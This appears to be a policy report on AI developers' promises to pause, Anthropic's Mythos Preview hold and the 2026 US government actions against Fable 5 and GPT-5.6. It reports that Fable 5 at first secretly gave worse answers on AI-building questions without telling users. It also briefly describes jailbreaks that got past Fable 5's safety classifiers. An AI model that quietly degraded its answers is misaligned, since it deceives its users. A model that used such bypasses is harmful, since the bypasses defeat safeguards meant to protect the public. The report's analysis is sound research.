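Anthropic replaced the promise mainly with disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on its released models and the riskiest internal ones, explaining why the company thinks their benefits justify the danger. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that it says are not hard commitments.

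Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that automated research could plausibly have caused. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

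| Version | If safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Interim measures, then withdrawal or a pause | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Delay highly capable models in two situations | No duty to delay unless Anthropic is clearly ahead |

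Neither situation covers a close race with one careless rival, which is when a developer would lose the most ground to competitors by waiting. Even the duty that comes with a clear lead may rarely apply, because developers now release flagship models so soon after one another.

The definition of "highly capable" has also narrowed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) excludes cases where AI dramatically speeds up research but other factors keep overall progress level. METR's estimate of a near-doubling on clearly defined tasks suggests the threshold may be near, although Anthropic's definition concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

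Anthropic can still choose to stop, and since April the policy has explicitly allowed it to pause in other circumstances. In November, Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He gave no test for that condition, so outsiders could not tell when it was met.

### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

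OpenAI's rules are similar. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve, it must "halt further development". In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

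That rule faced its first real test in August, when OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI paused training for two weeks, partly in response to those abilities, and released the model in September. Since OpenAI writes the standard for ending a halt, it largely controls how long the halt lasts.

OpenAI also writes in the framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's 2024 footnote was looser, since it set no minimum for safeguards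 and applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a more general condition. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Such clauses can lower the standard for everyone. Suppose two firms, A and B, both have safeguards that rate 90 out of 100. Each may relax its safeguards if the other's are weaker, as long as it stays 2 points ahead. But neither can inspect the other's safeguards properly, and each underrates them by 10 points.

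A believes B is at 80, so it drops to 82. B then believes A is at 72 and drops to 74. A then drops to 66, B to 58 and A to 50. Both firms have kept their word, and each honestly believes it is the more careful one. The decline stops only if the margin they keep is at least as large as their error. OpenAI's condition about overall danger may not prevent the decline either, because each 8-point step can look harmless even though the full 40-point fall would not.

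If both firms judged each other accurately, neither could invoke its clause and both would stay at 90. An outside examiner who tested both could therefore prevent this kind of decline. But an examiner would not help if B really released a model protected at only 50. A could then drop to 52, and the least careful firm would in effect set the standard.

Anthropic's current approach has a different weakness. Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead. In the example, two firms with this policy could both stay at 50 indefinitely, each willing to move to 90 once the other had. Anthropic has also promised to make a serious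 effort to match any better safeguard that a rival introduces at similar cost. That should help low-cost improvements spread, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay a model.

### Coordinated pausing

In September 2023, the same month as Anthropic's first policy, two other GovAI researchers proposed that developers respond to danger in the opposite way. Under the scheme of Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, one developer's discovery of a dangerous capability would oblige its rivals to stop too. It has five steps:

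1. Developers, or outside testers, check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any already on the market and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their work on similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
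5. Developers resume work only when they meet set safety thresholds.

A developer that reports a danger under this scheme does not fall behind, because its rivals stop as well. It therefore has less reason to avoid looking for dangers than if it had promised to stop on its own. But Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a capability must be or which models count as "similar". Rivals would argue about both, since a company might have to stop selling its model because of a fault found in another company's.

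Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of joint pausing. The weakest is voluntary and relies on public pressure, so it has the same enforcement problem as Anthropic's promise. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, they all hire one auditor and agree to stop if any of their models fails its tests. Binding contracts could make either agreement enforceable, but Alaga and Schuett see antitrust law as a major obstacle to joint pausing, though an independent go-between might reduce the problem. The strongest version is a law that requires both the tests and the pause.

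No group of leading developers has publicly adopted the scheme, though parts of it exist. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to share test results and incidents with other laboratories once it had level 3 models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models from several companies, as the common auditor would, but a bad result for one does not oblige the others to stop. Astra's Critical rating for hacking was a clear occasion for a coordinated pause, but OpenAI released the model, and by November Anthropic had released a stronger one.

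### What a promise to stop alone is worth

Anthropic's promise is not known to have stopped a release, and the company's review of the policy's first two and a half years mentions no pause. The review does credit the policy with making the company build better safeguards, including classifiers, programs that detect and block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The promise also worked well as a deadline for Anthropic's safety teams and as a model for others. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks.

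Competition made Anthropic's promise unlikely to hold. In the earlier example with two finished models, a developer whose rival has already released does $10bn better by releasing too. A promise changes that choice only if breaking it costs the developer more than $10bn in lost trust, and customers are unlikely to punish it that heavily. Anthropic's sales grew rapidly after it dropped its promise, although many other things affected them. It lost trust mostly among people who follow AI safety, some of whom had believed the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic had failed to correct that impression.

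They nevertheless defend the change. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for understating the danger of its own models. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, the option they prefer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical of the new policy but agrees that openly breaking a commitment is better than silently breaking it later.

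This defence is partly persuasive. A government that expects a company to stop by itself may delay making a rule, so it is safer for everyone to know that the company probably won't. But disclosure cannot fully replace the old promise. Williams and Freund note that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted others to act, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk while justifying the release would attract less attention. They also worry that other developers will weaken their own promises without adding the same transparency.

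After the promise ended, Anthropic still chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. But a company that says it can't stop alone has a particular duty to support rules that would stop everyone. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. Amodei's November proposals for legislation, and some voluntary steps towards them, partly answer that criticism.

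## Claude Mythos Preview: a developer holds back its own model

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after dropping its promise to stop even if competitors did not, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to let them repair their software first, because it feared that attackers would use such a model. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a slightly stronger model with new safeguards, for general use.

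The full delay was longer than nine weeks. Some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and a data leak had revealed its existence in March.

### Who got the model

Project Glasswing, as Anthropic called the scheme, started with eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws and staging attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100m of free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5.

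In early June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to the model, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The total was then about 200, including Google, a direct competitor. A strict deployment moratorium would have forbidden most of this access, because the partners were using the model in their own work rather than examining whether it was safe to release.

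Anthropic itself kept using the model, scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects for flaws, including software that its own systems depend on. It also continued training, and by June it had a successor, Mythos 5. Anthropic's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their work about tenfold.

Anthropic continued to release other models. Its best public model in April was Claude Opus 4.6, and by early June it had released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The hold therefore applied to one especially dangerous model and was much narrower than a moratorium.

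### What the defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) progress report. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.

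Repairs were much slower. Anthropic's figures for open-source software show how few of the flaws had reached the end of the process:

| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source projects, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
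| Patched | 75 |

Of the 530 reports, 175 went to maintainers without a prior check. If the unchecked flaws prove real at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched about 2%. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

By convention, people who discover a flaw keep it secret for up to 90 days while the maintainers patch it. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. So the hold was too short for the repairs it was supposed to allow, and the public depended on Fable 5's safeguards to protect it from the remaining flaws.

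In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the exercise "a fantastic PR move" and complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this left outsiders unable to check most of the count.

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, partly supports him. It found that the model was much better than its predecessors at turning a known flaw into a working attack, but that its advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The number of serious flaws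 recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May, but a surge in spending on searching for flaws may explain much of the increase.

Defenders could have done some of this work with models already on the market. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. Many organisations were short of people to check and install repairs, so a longer hold would have helped them more than a better model.

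### How Fable 5 handles dangerous requests

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's answers to train another). The weaker Opus 4.8 then answers the flagged request, and the user sees a notice. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which answers cybersecurity requests itself.

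Anthropic made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model sooner. The classifiers diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outsiders competing for rewards found no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such attack. It aims to make attacks slow and expensive enough that it can catch them, and it keeps all traffic for 30 days to help detect them.

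One of the original restrictions seemed to protect Anthropic from competitors. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter of Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building advanced AI without telling users. After angry criticism, Anthropic changed it to refuse such requests or openly pass them to a weaker model. Slowing other companies' AI research may have some safety value, but doing so secretly invites suspicion about a developer's other safeguards.

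On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, it called its safeguards robust enough for the release. One possible explanation is that it had wanted classifiers that could separate attackers from defenders, but settled for ones that block nearly the whole subject of cybersecurity.

Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company released Fable 5 because it had become more confident in its safeguards. But Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its share offering. In April, Anthropic had set no measurable test for ending the hold, so outsiders cannot tell how much commercial pressure influenced the decision. Three days after the launch, a US government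 order interrupted sales.

### How long Anthropic stayed ahead

| Rival model | Released in 2026 | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | April, with safeguards | Close to Mythos Preview, but weaker at exploiting flaws |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June, open weights | Similar to closed models 4 to 7 months older |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | August, open weights to follow | Comparable to Mythos models, according to Anthropic |
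| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro | October, open weights in November | Comparable to Mythos 5 in AISI's tests |

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced its hold. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the public version blocked risky requests, while vetted defenders could apply for looser limits. The only version with restricted access was GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less often. OpenAI therefore adopted in April roughly the same arrangement that Anthropic chose in June.

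The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had found the two models similarly capable. This first comparison understated Anthropic's lead because, as Epoch AI explains, some tests used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and on others both models scored too close to the maximum to show a difference.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also broke through a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no other model had done. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about three, a gap of about four months of ordinary progress. The estimate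 of the gap is rough, since the 90% range for Mythos Preview alone runs from 3 to 13 months.

Google's standing is harder to judge. Its 2025 model, Gemini 3 Pro, completed none of the simulated attacks in a test called CyScenarioBench, while Mythos Preview completed 29%. In June, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 outscored other models, including Google's latest, on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, but most of those benchmarks measured skills other than hacking.

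Open-weight models matter more for safety because anyone can remove their safeguards. Two security firms found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models on some tests, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Government testers rated it lower. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks and to the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

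In August, Z.ai also held back a model, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically for security work. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. By the end of September, Anthropic was describing GLM-5.3's hacking abilities as Mythos-class and its safeguards as weak (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026).

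Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and AISI's tests suggest that open models caught up a little later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Moonshot's model the first with open weights to reach that level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed an attack on a small simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the results do not show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

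Defenders therefore had five to seven months from Anthropic's announcement until anyone could download a comparable model, depending on whose assessment of GLM-5.3 is right. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months, but the first did so sooner.

### What waiting cost Anthropic

Anthropic's sales grew rapidly during the hold. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $30bn in April to $47bn in May, and that it raised $65bn from investors at a valuation of $965bn. Its first-quarter revenue was $4.73bn, according to Fortune (2026). Subtracting that from the half-year figure in Anthropic's prospectus leaves about $11.5bn for the second quarter. The $100m of free usage for Glasswing partners was less than 1% of that second-quarter revenue.

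Sales might have grown faster if Mythos Preview had been available to everyone. But the result differs from the earlier example of two developers with finished models, in which the one that waits loses customers to the one that releases. Anthropic still had the best product to sell. In June, Opus 4.8 ranked second on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, four points behind Fable 5 and ahead of every competitor's model. A developer whose second-best model is weaker than its rival's best would probably lose far more sales from the same delay.

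A shortage of computing power may also have reduced what Anthropic lost by waiting. When Fable 5 came out, the company planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and to add it back once there was enough capacity. Anthropic might have struggled to serve Mythos Preview to the public in April even if it had wanted to.

The effect on Anthropic's reputation was mixed but probably favourable. Simon Willison supported the restriction on the day of the announcement, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Others suspected the company of using the restriction to advertise the model's power. Both could be right, since a company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how capable the product is.

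The government became more interested in Anthropic as well. By early May, two months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models anyway, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The White House was also considering a formal role in vetting new models. Mythos Preview's abilities probably did more to cause this than Anthropic's decision to hold it back.

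### GPT-2, an earlier hold

OpenAI had held back a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published larger versions in stages and released the full model in November. By then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

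Two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published a replica in August, about six months after the announcement, after spending roughly $50,000 on cloud computing. OpenAI waited more than two months longer to release its own version, but it had no commercial product then and few sales to lose. It also planned to publish the weights, which it could never take back, whereas Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off. In both cases, outsiders caught up in about half a year, even though training a leading model had become much more expensive by 2026.

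### Whether a leader can wait

The hold on Mythos Preview is good evidence that a leading developer can delay a finished model without serious commercial harm. After GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic waited about seven more weeks to release Mythos Preview, five of them after Axios had described the two models as equally capable.

But Anthropic was never clearly behind during those weeks, either in hacking ability or in the models it sold, so the case cannot show whether a developer would keep waiting while customers left for a better product. It also offers little support for a hold of a year or more, since comparable open-weight models arrived well before a year had passed.

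Anthropic has kept one restriction for much longer than nine weeks. In December, customers still needed its approval to use its strongest models for hacking tasks without the usual blocks, although it had widened access in October through a three-tier scheme. Anthropic loses little revenue from the restriction because it affects few sessions and the company can still sell every other use of the model. A developer can probably maintain such a partial hold even after its rivals catch up. But the hold protects the public less now that an attacker refused by Claude can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

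## Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: the US government intervenes in releases

After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, officials in Washington also wanted a say in releases. On 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic launched Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary pre-release review. Ten days later his administration used a different power to force Fable 5 off the market, and by the end of the month OpenAI was holding back a model at the government's request.

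### A voluntary review

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to prepare the review system. They had to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American electronic intelligence agency, would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model met that definition, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose its first outside users.

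The government would have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners". The public might have to wait longer, although WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* described the 30 days as time before a public release. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them.

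Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is in the right place, and a developer has to ask to find out whether a model crosses it.

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, then cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had just spoken to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and to Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Musk and Meta both said the conversations with Musk and Zuckerberg took place only after Trump had dropped the order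 (The Jakarta Post, 2026). The evidence for Sacks's influence is stronger, because one official said he had "derailed" the signing.

Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived the plan with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Some people involved wanted to make testing mandatory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with keeping testing voluntary and cutting the review period to 30 days. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* calls the shorter review period the biggest difference between the two versions. Axios also reports that Sacks and another official, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the sentence ruling out licensing. The leaked May draft already contained that sentence, so they may have been defending it rather than adding it.

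The shorter period matters commercially because, at the pace of OpenAI's autumn releases, a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model remained the company's best. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted that a developer who took part would release later than one who did not, but thought the security gain was worth the delay. They also doubted that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had enough resources to review every model in the queue.

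Their main worry was that the White House had no settled process. On 26 May, 17 days before the government acted against Fable 5, they predicted that officials would respond to a threat with whatever they could put together under political pressure.

### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its computing suppliers, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch on 9 June. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes how an urgent report from Amazon set off a scramble inside the White House. At least five other companies contacted senior officials, according to The Decoder.

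On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but Anthropic refused. At about 5:20 pm the government sent a legal order giving the company 90 minutes to comply. The model was offline by 10 pm.

The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times (2026).

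"Foreign national" covered anyone, anywhere, who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order went further than a deployment moratorium in one respect, because it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that such a rule might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. But the order did not stop Anthropic from training new models, and its American staff could legally keep using Fable 5 internally.

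### A dispute about the danger

Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the bypass could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon. The administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws. It also said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which remained on sale, could do the same kind of work.

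Anthropic later tested this claim on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told The Decoder that defenders use the technique.

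Anthropic ran these tests and chose that reviewer, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. A narrow bypass could still have signaled that a broader one was coming, and a broader one would have exposed abilities close to those of Mythos 5. That would have been a reasonable argument for caution, but Lutnick did not make it.

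The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but this testing did not prevent the dispute. There was no agreed standard for how serious a narrow jailbreak had to be before the government should act.

Without such a standard, almost any model could fail. Anthropic wrote that the government's approach would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. That would have been a deployment moratorium in effect, but the government applied the approach to only one company.

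### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department relied on export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Under these rules, it can require a company to get a licence by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter, without consulting the public first. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented.

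Export rules can also apply inside the United States. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law may treat this as an export to that person's home country. It is hard to decide whether someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives any technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using the model probably does not count as an export. A user sees the model's answers but never its weights, architecture or source code. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and in 2016 the Commerce Department decided that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it. Lutnick also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to foreigners from every country.

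The government's best reply is that a rival could collect enough of a model's answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. But the export rules already exempt the compiled form of ordinary software from this treatment, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the risk of laborious copying should matter more for a model.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal framework plausible on its face. Some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters do not work. He notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that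 existing law covered it.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A short hold can therefore succeed even if its legal basis is uncertain, because a company threatened with criminal penalties will usually comply before it challenges the order. But a year-long hold would give the courts time to rule.

The decision also faced few checks within government. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

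### How the models came back

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, negotiated with Lutnick and other officials. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Amodei stayed out of the talks with the Commerce Department, which people familiar with them said reduced the friction. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) also credits Bessent and Wiles with getting the administration and the company talking again.

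On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", which Anthropic described as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the public version, which stayed blocked. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, since they could inspect a short list of American organisations but not the public.

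The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after about 18 days offline. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners.

In return, Anthropic changed the product. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the price of stopping more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It also made four promises to the government:

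- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in developing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this extended work that Anthropic was already doing. But three weeks after Trump made early access voluntary, his administration was negotiating for it with a company whose best product it had just shut down. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

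Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily someone could discover the technique. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first measure. Anthropic had just lost its best product and has an obvious interest in that result. But the measure is sensible, because a regulator who ignores what other models can already do will sometimes remove a product while attackers can still do the same harm with other models.

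During the interruption, customers had to go back to older Claude models or use a competitor's. Axios reported that allied countries lost some of their cyber defence capacity. OpenAI continued to sell GPT-5.5, and in the same month Z.ai released the open weights of GLM-5.2, which no American order could recall.

### GPT-5.6: a request in place of an order

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone. On 24 June, Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked the company to release it first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", according to a memo quoted in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit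 next model release* (Axios, 2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

In public, OpenAI described a smaller role for the government. Its announcement of 26 June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), refers to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI could have shared the names without giving the government a veto, but Altman's memo implies that officials could refuse a customer, and Wingrove and Metz also wrote that the government had approved the partners.

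OpenAI did not believe the model was dangerous enough to keep from the public. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three versions, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but could not turn them into a complete attack by itself, so it fell short of the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. But the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark while producing about a third as much text, which may explain why officials were concerned.

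The company complied, but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it was cooperating because that was the quickest way to a wide release. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, the administration allowed a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. By then, officials had decided who could use the strongest models of two competing companies.

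| Model | How the government intervened | Who had access during the hold | Length of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Export order, after launch | No customers | About 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | Export order, after launch | No customers at first | 14 days until the first partners returned |
| GPT-5.6 | Request, before launch | A small group of partners | 12 days until clearance |

OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 without being ordered to because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The shutdown of Fable 5 showed every developer that the government could seriously harm a company the same day it acted, so officials could then get a delay by asking for one.

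### An unpublished framework

The agencies finished their testing framework in early August, close to the 60-day deadline, and the White House kept it secret. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted that outsiders did not know who is allowed to see the framework, which models it covers, or whether a developer that takes part may still share its model with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers for early access.

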